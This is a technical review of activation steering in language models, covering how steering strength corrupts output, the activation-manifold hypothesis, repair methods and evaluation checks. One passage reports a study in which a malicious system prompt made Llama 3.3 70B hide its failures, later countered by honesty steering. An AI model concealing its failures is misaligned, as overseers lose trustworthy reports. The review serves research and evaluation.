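At α = 100 the two prompts give practically the same answer. The stray symbol is the most likely token, but its probability stays at about 55%, whereas without normalisation it would approach 100%. Because the probabilities level off, cross-entropy does too, but at a high value, since the model now predicts every text with the same distribution.

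The proof assumes that steering reaches every token position. If it reaches only one, as in the quiz experiment, the argument still applies to the token written right after that position but not to later ones.

A limit does not show how strong the steering must be for the model to get close to it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give raw strengths, up to 200 in most of their plots of token probabilities.

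### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models range from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. In the main experiments, the comparison group was 500 texts that the model to be steered had written from an empty prompt.

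In the middle layers, most of the plotted tokens rose and fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. The most probable tokens at α = 200 were usually relevant words: "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. Extreme steering can therefore produce a string of words on the right subject rather than gibberish. When the researchers steered early layers, fewer of the most probable tokens were related to the concept, and with strongly negative α, none of the plotted tokens were.

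The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would win. In the simplified model, the token with the highest M wins. In the real models, this generally held only when steering the last layer; at intermediate layers, other tokens often won. The bump is well supported as a pattern, but M can't reliably identify the dangerous tokens in advance.

To measure how often the concept appeared in whole outputs, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each continuation expressed the concept. The curves of frequency against strength were mostly S-shaped, as the theory predicts, but some dipped partway. In those cases, the most likely next token at certain strengths was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated into punctuation. The simplified model cannot produce such a dip, because in it the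 target concept's total probability can only increase as strength rises.

One dip, which appeared when Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, had a different cause. At low strengths, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak. A stricter judge prompt removed most of that peak.

The original judging prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. A model that wrote only "joyful joyful joyful" would get full marks. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety graders can similarly count repeated words, repeated punctuation or placeholder fragments as successful steering, although the output is incoherent.

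Cross-entropy matched the theory most closely. On a million tokens of web text, it formed a U shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at high strengths. These models are not perfectly trained, so their cross-entropy could have been lower at some small non-zero α. The U shape appeared anyway, which suggests that assuming perfect training introduces little error on this kind of text. For the concept of evil, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell as steering grew stronger.

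They suggest choosing a strength in two steps. The experimenter first finds the highest strength before the output clearly degenerates, either because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because the prompt no longer affects it. The experimenter then picks the strength below that limit that best expresses the concept without raising cross-entropy beyond a set amount.

### From 313 coherent answers to four

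A small increase in steering strength can turn usable output into useless output. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, by adding vectors at the first 16. They tested the model on 313 prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 counted as coherent.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Mean coherence |
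|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 (20%) | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 (1%) | 4.30 |

At strength 3, most of the failed answers scored far below the coherence threshold of 50. The mean across all answers was 26, and the 63 coherent answers each scored above 50, so the other 250 averaged at most about 20. The mean therefore reflects a mix of mostly badly broken answers and a fifth that still made sense, rather than a slight drop in quality across all of them.

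For one prompt, the output at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. At strength 5, it began with a line-break tag followed by end-of-text and end-of-turn markers. Both are decoding corruption, but the counts may include other failures. The judge also considered relevance to the question, so a fluent answer on the wrong subject could have scored below 50.

The strengths 1, 3 and 5 are also raw values, and Cao and colleagues don't report the relative strength. Steering at 16 layers also has a cumulative effect, because the residual stream carries each added vector forward to the next layer. If the 16 vectors point in similar directions, their sum could be many times larger than the vector added at one layer.

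The breaking point also depends on how well the vector suits the prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on small Gemma and Llama chat models in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026). For each test prompt, they measured the activation with and without an added instruction to express the concept, and used the difference as the ideal direction for that prompt. They then split the ordinary steering vector into a part along this direction and a remainder at right angles to it, and shrank the remainder step by step.

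With the full remainder, both the concept and invalid output appeared at lower strengths. The output was most stable with no remainder. Gao and colleagues conclude that the remainder makes steering more powerful and more fragile. Vector length may explain some of this, because shrinking the remainder shortens the whole vector, and the same multiplier then gives a smaller push. Rescaling each trimmed vector to its original length would separate the two explanations.

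### The same text for every prompt

Corrupted output takes at least three forms: text that no longer depends on the prompt, a stray symbol after which the text recovers, and a repetition loop. The theory of steering strength covers some of these forms much more fully than others.

In the limit of large steering strength, the generated text should not depend on the prompt. If steering continues at every generated token, the next-token distribution at each position approaches the same fixed distribution. Greedy decoding would then keep repeating one token, while sampling would produce a random mixture of the tokens that the vector makes more likely.

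Confirming this form requires outputs from several prompts. The near-empty answer from Qwen3.5-27B at strength 5 looks like an example, but we can't tell from one answer whether other prompts gave the same text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which covers the related task of describing activations in words, counts how many outputs are identical to an output for a different input, ignoring capitalization and spacing. This simple measure would work here, but it finds only exact copies, so it would miss random mixtures drawn from a single distribution.

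Text can be badly corrupted long before it reaches this limit. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a small Qwen model away from three features at once and asked for a tomato soup recipe. The output began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed meaningless quantities such as "Vc. 100+". The recipe was useless but still recognisably about tomato soup, so the prompt was still having an effect.

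### A stray symbol and recovery

The theory explains how a very unlikely token can become the most likely one when the steering is strong enough. It doesn't explain the recovery, which depends on how the model continues once the symbol is part of its context.

Recovery is not very surprising when steering affects only one token, as in the quiz questions. But some models recover even while steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports this for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked the model a question about probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model went off topic, corrected itself and made a second attempt, which scored 75 out of 100. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

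Smaller models in the same study typically stayed on the wrong subject throughout. The study shows recovery from semantic drift, so it doesn't establish that a large model would also recover from corrupted tokens, such as a string of symbols. It does show that damage at one point in a steered text doesn't always spread to the rest.

### Why repetition loops are harder to explain

The theorems about token probabilities cover only the next token in a fixed context, whereas a loop develops over many tokens. The cross-entropy theorem covers many contexts, but they all come from the training data, and a steered model soon has to continue its own output.

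*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* states the difference precisely. In this 2026 paper, the total divergence between a steered and an unsteered model over a text of T tokens is

D = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T

where each term is the average difference between the two models' predictions for one token. The average is over beginnings that the steered model has written. Multiplying the damage at one ordinary token by the length of the text would therefore give the wrong total, because steering also changes the contexts in which the later damage occurs.

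Even the right total could fail to reveal a loop. After the same sentence has appeared five times, an unsteered model may also assign high probability to a sixth repetition. The steered and unsteered models' predictions would then be nearly identical, and the later terms in the total would be close to zero, even though the text has become worthless.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes how loops sustain themselves in reasoning models without steering. When these models predict the next token, they attend mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once repetitions fill the recent text, the model attends to them more and assigns a higher probability to repeating them, and each new copy strengthens the effect. Steering may therefore only need to start a loop. If the strength test on Qwen3.5-27B followed the schedule of the paper's main experiments, steering covered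 only the prompt and the first three generated tokens, and the model produced the rest of the corrupted text without further steering.

Not all loops work this way. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary prose with repetition encouraged by examples in the prompt. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and attention heads contribute differently to the first few repetitions than to later ones. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every loop in steered text.

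Loops are also easy to undercount. A common detector flags an output if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used it on 96 answers from the small Qwen model, steered along one feature with a vector about a third as long as the average prompt activation. The detector flagged none of them, although the variety of words had fallen to 46% of its unsteered level. Only 12 answers passed a stricter check for varied wording and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 without steering. Many answers kept returning to phrases such as "I ponder on the nature", which the detector misses because no single word appears six times in a row.

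Repeated four-word sequences are a better sign of corrupted text than repeated single words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* flags an output if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats. This test catches a 40-word output made of one repeated five-word phrase, which the detector for single words would miss. The output has 37 overlapping four-word sequences but only five different ones, so the repeated share is 1 − 5/37, or 86%.

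Models also produce degenerate text without steering, particularly when they write at length. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model wrote long passages in the style of Joseph Conrad's sea story while trying to follow a planned rise and fall in the storm. In one set of runs, a judge marked these shares of passages as degenerate:

| Method | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|
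| Prompting only | 44% |
| No steering | 50% |
| Steering with adaptive strength | 58% |
| Steering with fixed strength | 65% |

Half of the passages would have failed without steering, so steering doesn't account for all of the two thirds that failed in the last row. The judge's definition was also broad. It covered incoherent language, stories that drifted from their plot, and passages in which the model went back to responding as an assistant.

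The researchers also tried to steer against degeneration, using a vector that pointed from degenerate passages towards Conrad's prose. Strong settings made the text worse, so they chose weak ones. The vector made no detectable difference when it was left on throughout.

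## Does leaving the model's usual activations explain the damage?

Tang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that stray symbols appeared in their quiz questions because steering had pushed an activation off the activation manifold. This is a common explanation. Ordinary inputs produce activations in only a small part of the available space, and training has shaped the later layers to process those activations. According to the activation-manifold hypothesis, steering damages the output because it moves activations to places where training did not determine what the later layers should do.

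The hypothesis is hard to test because strong steering changes several things at once. It moves the activation away from the model's usual ones, increases its norm, and adds more to the scores of some tokens. In the simplified theory of steering strength, which doesn't assume a manifold of usual activations, the addition to token scores is enough to cause damage by itself.

### Preference and utility

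Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned the hypothesis into formulas. They wanted to separate how far a model leans towards a concept from how well it can still do its task. Each test prompt comes with a matched pair of completions, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. For a restaurant review, the pair might be "The food was excellent" and "The food was terrible". If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to these two completions, then

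preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures how likely the model is to write one completion rather than the other, and utility measures how likely it is to write either of them rather than something else. The utility measure assumes that an undamaged model would assign a reasonable probability to both completions.

Suppose steering changes the two probabilities as follows.

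| | P₊ | P₋ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.10 | −2.44 |
| After steering | 0.03 | 0.005 | 1.79 | −3.32 |

The model used to favour the negative review by three to one and now favours the positive one by six to one. The combined probability of the two reviews has fallen from 8% to 3.5%, so the utility log-odds has dropped by 0.87.

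That drop doesn't necessarily mean the text got worse. After steering, other completions have 96.5% of the probability, and they include both gibberish and "The food was superb". A vector that made the model write flawless positive reviews in new words would also lower this measure.

The method also assumes that preference and utility are independent, so that P₊ is the probability of a valid answer multiplied by the probability of a positive one. Any two probabilities can be split this way, so the calculation can't test the assumption. If steering garbled only the negative reviews, P₋ would fall and P₊ would not, and the formulas would count much of the damage as a stronger preference.

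### A curve that fits almost anything

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B at many steering strengths, using prompts about psychopathy, power seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Preference changed in a straight line at low strengths (the linear region), then bent (the transitional region) and levelled off (the convergence region). Utility was highest near zero strength, declined on both sides and also levelled off. The curves looked much the same when the researchers scaled a change to the model's weights instead of a steering vector.

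To explain these shapes, they introduced a validity function D, which is 1 when the later layers can process an activation normally and approaches 0 as it moves away from the manifold. The validity-decay curve is

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the activation is on the manifold, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own α₀, L and p. The two log-odds are then

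preference = (kα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = c′ · D(α) + b′

where *k* measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants. While D is close to 1, preference is a straight line with slope *k*. Utility has no such slope, because Xu and colleagues assume that the vector has almost no component along whatever direction controls utility. Under that assumption, only falling validity can lower it.

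The curves fitted the measurements closely. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was above 0.95 in most combinations of model, method and task, and its lowest value was 0.83.

But the preference formula would fit many curves, because it has nine adjustable numbers, or eight once its two halves have to meet at zero. Changing only *p* can produce three quite different shapes. The table gives the preference log-odds with *k* = 1, L = 100 and the other constants at zero.

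| α | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Preference keeps rising when p = 0.25, levels off when p = 0.5, and falls back to where it started when p = 1. A good fit to any one of these curves wouldn't show that a manifold produced it.

As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted curves to training questions and applied them to test questions without refitting, with mixed results. For steering vectors, the utility curves had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 combinations, but the preference curves did worse. For the difference-of-means vector on psychopathy in Gemma, R² fell from 0.97 to −0.14, which means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. The worst result, −12.03, came from a weight change in Qwen. The utility curves capture a real regularity, but similar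 questions would probably respond similarly to steering whatever the reason for the damage.

Xu and colleagues did not measure the manifold and deliberately left its shape open, so they never compared a steered activation's distance from ordinary ones with the loss of utility. When utility sometimes peaked slightly away from zero, they suggested that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". That is hard to reconcile with their starting assumption that ordinary inputs produce activations on or near the manifold. It also means that the manifold's location is inferred from the fit. A simpler explanation is that the models are imperfectly trained and a little steering happened to help. Normalisation, which makes the output stabilise at high steering strengths, could likewise explain the levelling off.

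Xu and colleagues also trained a vector with a new objective, SPLIT, which keeps both completions likely while widening the gap between them. On AxBench, SPLIT's combined score for concept, instruction following and fluency in Gemma was 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier training method and 1.06 for difference of means. In Qwen, SPLIT beat the best earlier method by only 0.01. The objective doesn't use a manifold, so these gains can't confirm that one exists.

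### Moving steered activations back

If distance from ordinary activations causes the damage, then moving a steered activation back should restore the text without undoing the steering. Trying this is a better test than plotting damage against distance.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for repairing steered activations. The researchers trained diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations that Llama models produced while processing web pages. The diffusion models learned to turn random noise into realistic activations. To repair a steered activation, the tool mixes it half and half with noise, which blurs its details. A diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps and fills in typical details.

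The repair reduced repetition. Without the repair, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model steered towards positive sentiment continued a sentence about government plans with "to build a new 1,000,000,000" and went on adding zeros. With the repair, it wrote about a 1,000-kilometre railway line. The repair also removed a loop about being "a very good student" from another sentence.

Luo and colleagues tested the repair on sentiment, on three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and on 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. They plotted concept scores against fluency over a range of strengths, and the repair gave a better trade-off between the two in all three settings. Weaker steering can't explain this, because the unrepaired curve already includes lower strengths. For the evil persona, the repaired model was as fluent at strength 3 as the unrepaired model was at strength 2. For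 sentiment, the repaired model with a vector 1.6 times as long as the average activation was as fluent as the unrepaired model with one 1.2 times as long.

The gains were largest when the vector was at least as long as the activation. This fits the hypothesis, because gently steered activations should need little repair. In a smaller Llama, diffusion models trained with more computing power also repaired activations better. These results are good evidence that unusual activations cause some of the lost fluency.

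The repair didn't remove all of the damage. In the evil persona example, the matching fluency score was only 34 out of 100, and one repaired answer trailed off into "endless drudg madness". The tool also raised the model's cross-entropy by about 0.05 when applied to ordinary, unsteered activations.

### Following a curve through the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied tasks simple enough that they could map the manifold directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop with the days in order, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

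They then replaced the model's activation with points along one of two paths from one day to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. One path followed the loop. The other was the straight line that adding more and more of a difference-of-means vector would follow.

A straight line between two points on a circle strays further from the circle when the points are further apart. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle. The midpoint between days three steps apart is only 0.22 from the centre, in a region that no day occupies.

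Along the loop, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any day. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the steered probabilities with those the model gives naturally. Their distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* is

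−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. Added up along the path, the distance from natural outputs was 0.34 for the loop and 0.93 for the straight line. The same comparison for months, letters and ages also favoured the curved path, and across the four tasks the straight line strayed 2.8 times as far on average.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. Starting from natural outputs, they searched for activations that would produce them, without requiring those activations to be near the loop. The activations still followed the loop fairly well, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker in the experiment on ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

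This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers located the manifold before testing what happens away from it. The case is narrow, though, since days and months have a known order and the experiment looked at only one output token. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable curve. The two paths also start and end in the same places, so following the loop helps mainly at intermediate steering strengths and gains little for someone who only wants to turn Tuesday into Friday.

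### Rescaling and clamping

Cheaper repairs don't need a map of the manifold. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combined three of them while steering models away from toxic text or towards fear and sadness:

- Norm rescaling shrinks the steered activation to its original length.
- Clamping limits how far the activation can extend along the steering vector.
- A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already written.

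On part of the toxicity test with Gemma 2 2B, switching on all three reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. They were only switched on together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The repetition penalty affects which tokens are chosen and doesn't change the activations, so the drop in repetition isn't evidence about the manifold.

Rescaling restores an activation's length but not its direction. In the toy model with the tokens "yes", "no" and "§", steering at α = 6 moves the activation from (1, 2) to (13, 8) and gives the stray symbol a probability of 88%. Shrinking the result to the original activation's length gives about (1.90, 1.17). This lowers the symbol's probability to 48%, but the symbol is still the most likely token.

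The rescaled activation is also only 1.2 units from where it started, whereas the full vector moved it 13.4 units. Clamping also weakens the steering. Suppose an activation already extends 20 units along the vector and steering adds 35, the strength that Eshraghi and colleagues used for sadness in Gemma. Their upper limit of 40 reduces that increase to 20. They argue that the better text doesn't come from weaker steering, because they applied the same vector with and without the guards. But the guards reduce the vector's effect on the activation, and this comparison includes no toxicity scores. Without the guards, a lower α might have produced equally fluent text.

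### Steering only some of the tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues mainly proposed steering a random selection of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. In their plots for Gemma, perplexity and repetition generally rose with the share of tokens steered. Steering toward emotions took a larger share of tokens. In Gemma, the probability of fear rose by 0.108 with about half the tokens steered and by 0.251 with 87% steered. The best steering strength also tended to be higher when fewer tokens were steered, which offsets some of the benefit.

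A more selective approach steers only the tokens that seem to need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests two ways to do this. Both use a classifier that separates, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones, and measure how far each token's activation extends along the steering vector. If the activation is on the honest side of the classifier's boundary, they leave it unchanged. Otherwise, target projection moves it to a fixed point along the vector, while mirror projection reflects it across the boundary.

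Suppose the boundary is at 10 and the target at 18. Target projection moves activations at 4 and 9 to 18, while plain reflection moves them to 16 and 11. Both methods leave an activation at 12 unchanged. Reflection therefore moves the activations of tokens just below the boundary only slightly.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a malicious system prompt that told it to hide its failures or dismiss people's feelings. They then tried to undo the effect by steering. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

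| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

In single answers, the selective methods had no consistent advantage over a fixed vector. Over conversations of five or ten turns, however, the fixed vector caused the most repetition and mirror projection the least. The fixed vector also lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. Mirror projection preserved these scores best, and target projection preserved them too, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, activations for neutral prompts, such as ordinary exam questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary, so target projection changed them even though the prompts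 had nothing to do with lying.

These benefits probably don't come from keeping the steered activations close to the model's usual ones. The best target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers, and the best one for compassion was 24 above. These figures somewhat exaggerate the distance, because the standard deviations come from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The mirror method also worked best when it overshot the reflection by a factor of three or four. The benefits more likely come from leaving many tokens unsteered, which both methods do.

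Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the all-or-nothing boundary with a gradual one. Their method, DSAS, trains a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability *g* that an activation comes from unwanted text, such as toxic language. For an added vector, the steered activation becomes

h′ = h + g · αv

so a token with *g* = 0.9 gets nearly the full push and one with *g* = 0.05 gets almost none. Training needs only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The table compares a difference-of-means vector with and without DSAS.

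| Model | Steering | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% |
| | Always on | 13.7% | 14.27 | 60.0% |
| | With DSAS | 8.6% | 14.16 | 59.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 18.5% | 14.81 | 53.1% |
| | Always on | 4.5% | 15.52 | 51.8% |
| | With DSAS | 3.5% | 14.78 | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| | Always on | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
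| | With DSAS | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |

The perplexity and accuracy figures are similar partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept perplexity within 5% and MMLU accuracy within 3% of the unsteered model, then picked the one with the lowest toxicity. The benefit of DSAS therefore shows up mainly as lower toxicity for about the same damage.

Perplexity and MMLU measure the effect on harmless text. To show the effect on steered text, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content and steered a model away from them. With the vector always on, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a passage about programming. With DSAS at twice the strength, it wrote a normal story about an old man and his children. But it continued "A monkey loves eating" with "numbers", then described a monkey that lives in a text file, which avoided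 bananas but made no sense. When DSAS controlled a different kind of steering, the model wrote that the monkey ate cheese at an hourly rate.

DSAS therefore protects prompts that don't need steering, but it can't repair the damage steering does on prompts that do. Its success suggests that much of the damage on general benchmarks comes from steering text unnecessarily. That would be true whether or not leaving the manifold causes the damage.

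### Ordinary activations can still be wrong

A steered activation can be ordinary for the model and still be wrong for the prompt. In the toy model for logic questions, an activation is also the pair of logits for "entailment" and "contradiction". If a true hypothesis produces (5, 3) and a false one produces (3, 5), steering the true one by (−2, 2) gives (3, 5), the activation that the model normally has for the false one. Its distance from ordinary activations is zero and the text will be fluent, but the answer is wrong. A repair that only checks whether an activation is ordinary would not change it.

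The weekday experiment shows that steering can cause a wrong answer while keeping the activation within the model's usual range. Four days after Monday is Friday, but the researchers could move the activation along the loop to Sunday, and the model would then favour Sunday. Every activation along the way is ordinary for some question about weekdays, but only the one for Friday is right here. Answer bias can work in the same way. A vector that makes the model favour "contradiction" may move an activation to where it would normally be when the model gives that answer without steering.

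Luo and colleagues' examples suggest that a repair can turn corrupted text into semantic drift. They asked Llama to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 while steering it towards a feature for names and dates. Without the repair, the model wrote a long list of lettered answer options. With the repair, it wrote a readable history of a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983 and solved by a computer in the 1990s. The repaired text matches the feature much better but doesn't attempt the problem.

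Another prompt was a question about what to do on a trip to Okinawa, with steering towards a feature for changes in data or statistics. The unrepaired text recommended a suspension bridge with impossible dimensions. The repaired text discussed temperatures and then turned into a request for recommendations. Steering may not have caused the request, because this Llama had no chat training and might have continued the question in the traveller's voice anyway. Luo and colleagues print no unsteered answers for comparison.

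The diffusion model cannot prevent such drift because it never receives the prompt. It processes one token's activation at a time and learns which activations are common in general, not which ones suit a particular question. Luo and colleagues suggest also giving it the original activation to reduce the loss of information. This might keep more of the prompt's content, but the repair would need a limit. The activation that best suits the prompt is often the unsteered one, and restoring it completely would also remove the intended effect of steering.

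Selective steering can reduce answer bias on prompts it does not steer. A vector that favoured one letter would lower accuracy on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, and mirror projection preserved those scores better than a fixed vector did. But the bias would remain on prompts that receive the vector. To protect Yuan and Vlachos's entailment questions from a push towards "contradiction", a classifier would have to recognise which hypotheses are true, which is the task the model itself was supposed to do.

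None of the five repair studies counted labels before and after a repair or compared repaired summaries with their sources. The honesty experiment comes closest, because its judge was told which failures the model was supposed to admit. In that experiment, target projection scored 77 and the fixed vector scored 75, so nearly all of the improvement came from the honesty vector itself.

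## How to tell the failures apart

Checking a steered model's output in a fixed order helps tell failures apart, because a later check can be meaningless if an earlier one fails. Stray symbols contain no reasoning to judge, and a wrong answer can't be attributed to steering if the model gave the same answer without it. The checks here start with the unsteered baseline and end with the model's reasoning. Four controls then help find the cause of a failure.

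### Start with the unsteered model

An evaluator should run the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, with the same decoding settings and scoring program, and save every answer. Comparing the two models' answers to each question shows which errors are new, which can't be seen from average scores. If the model samples its tokens at random, a second unsteered run shows how many answers change by chance.

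The baseline also shows whether a test can detect damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested several models on GSM8K, and Gemma 2 2B scored zero with and without steering. It often gave the correct answer but not in the required format. A score of zero can't fall, so this result was no evidence that steering was harmless. Under more lenient marking, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well, which is better evidence. A constant answer causes a similar problem, as with the Llama 2 model in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* that answered "no" to every syllogism.

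### Check that the output is readable

Outputs that are empty, cut off or missing an answer need to be counted separately from wrong answers, because otherwise a change of format looks like a loss of ability. A more lenient search can recover some answers the scoring program missed, and a person can read a sample of the rest.

A limit on length can also cut off a good answer. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) told its judge not to lower the fluency score because of where a response stopped, but to give zero to text that kept repeating one phrase. If steered answers reach the limit more often than unsteered ones, rerunning a few with a higher limit will usually show whether they are long answers that finish or loops that continue.

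### Measure fluency and repetition separately

Perplexity is good for detecting stray symbols, which are improbable, but bad for detecting loops, because each new copy of a phrase is easy to predict from the earlier ones. If an output is a five-token phrase written ten times, and the first copy has a perplexity of 20 and the other nine have a perplexity of 1.1, the whole output has a perplexity of about 1.5. Ordinary prose might score 10, so the loop would look better.

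Perplexity can fail to detect repetitive text. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) steered a Qwen model towards formal language. At one strength, the text included passages such as "singular and singularly singular singular and singularly singular", but its perplexity was only 1.15 times the unsteered level. A filter that rejected text above ten times the unsteered level would have accepted it. At three weaker strengths, perplexity was below the unsteered level. Scoring the text with a second model gave similar results, so the cause wasn't the steered model assigning high probability to its own phrases.

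Stock phrases can also lower perplexity. Goyal and Daumé measured perplexity only on neutral requests, because a model that answers every dangerous-sounding request with the same short refusal would appear very fluent. Comparing the number of repeated four-word sequences in steered and unsteered text catches most of what perplexity misses.

Model judges can detect repetition, but they are less reliable on fluency than on simpler questions. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared a judge with human readers on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. The judge agreed with the readers on 97% of topics and 99% of sentiments, but on only 73% of fluency scores. For texts that it gave the middle fluency score, agreement was 55%. Dull but sensible prose and half-broken prose can both get a middle score, so a judge may rate dull text as incoherent. Separate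 questions about grammar, repetition and sense would make the two easier to tell apart.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the result. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), a judge preferred one steering method over another in 20, 24 or 33 of the same 50 comparisons, depending on which of three wordings the researchers used. An evaluator who changes the wording between the baseline and the steered run could therefore measure a difference that steering did not cause.

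### Check the subject and the question

If the text is readable, the next check is whether it still answers the prompt. For summaries and rewrites, this includes comparing each claim with the source. The unsteered output needs the same check, since models also go off topic without steering.

Judge models tend to overrate how closely a reply follows its instruction. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge rated 176 replies as strongly related to their instructions, but human annotators rated them as only weakly related. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the model defined what a belief is. A harder test is to show the judge an output with several prompts and ask which prompt the output answers. If the judge can't pick the right one, the text has probably drifted.

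Relevance and fluency also need separate scores. Yang and colleagues follow a common practice and combine concept, relevance and fluency, each scored from 0 to 2, into a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and so does one with 2, 2 and 1, although the first has drifted a little and the second is clumsily written. The overall score is therefore useful for choosing a steering strength, but not for identifying which failure occurred.

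### Move the options

For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should next reassign the letters among the options, without recomputing the vector. If steering favours a meaning, the model will choose the same option under its new letter, but if it favours a letter, the model will keep choosing that letter even though it now labels a different option.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered models on multiple-choice questions about social norms. They built their vectors with A standing for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then tried the five other ways of assigning the letters. They measured how much steering widened the log-probability gap between the target option and the one it was meant to replace, subtracted the effect of random vectors, and averaged the results over four models with seven to nine billion parameters.

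With the original letters, the gap widened by 4.63. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", the gap widened by 3.00 when measured by the old letters but shrank by 0.33 when measured by meaning. The effect on the old letters was larger than the effect on meaning in all five arrangements. Someone who tested only the original arrangement would have credited the strong effect to meaning.

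If A always comes first, moving the options can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. So Gao and colleagues also shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In every model, the effect followed the label more than the row. A weaker effect carried over from C to Z and 3, so the vectors were not tied to one particular token.

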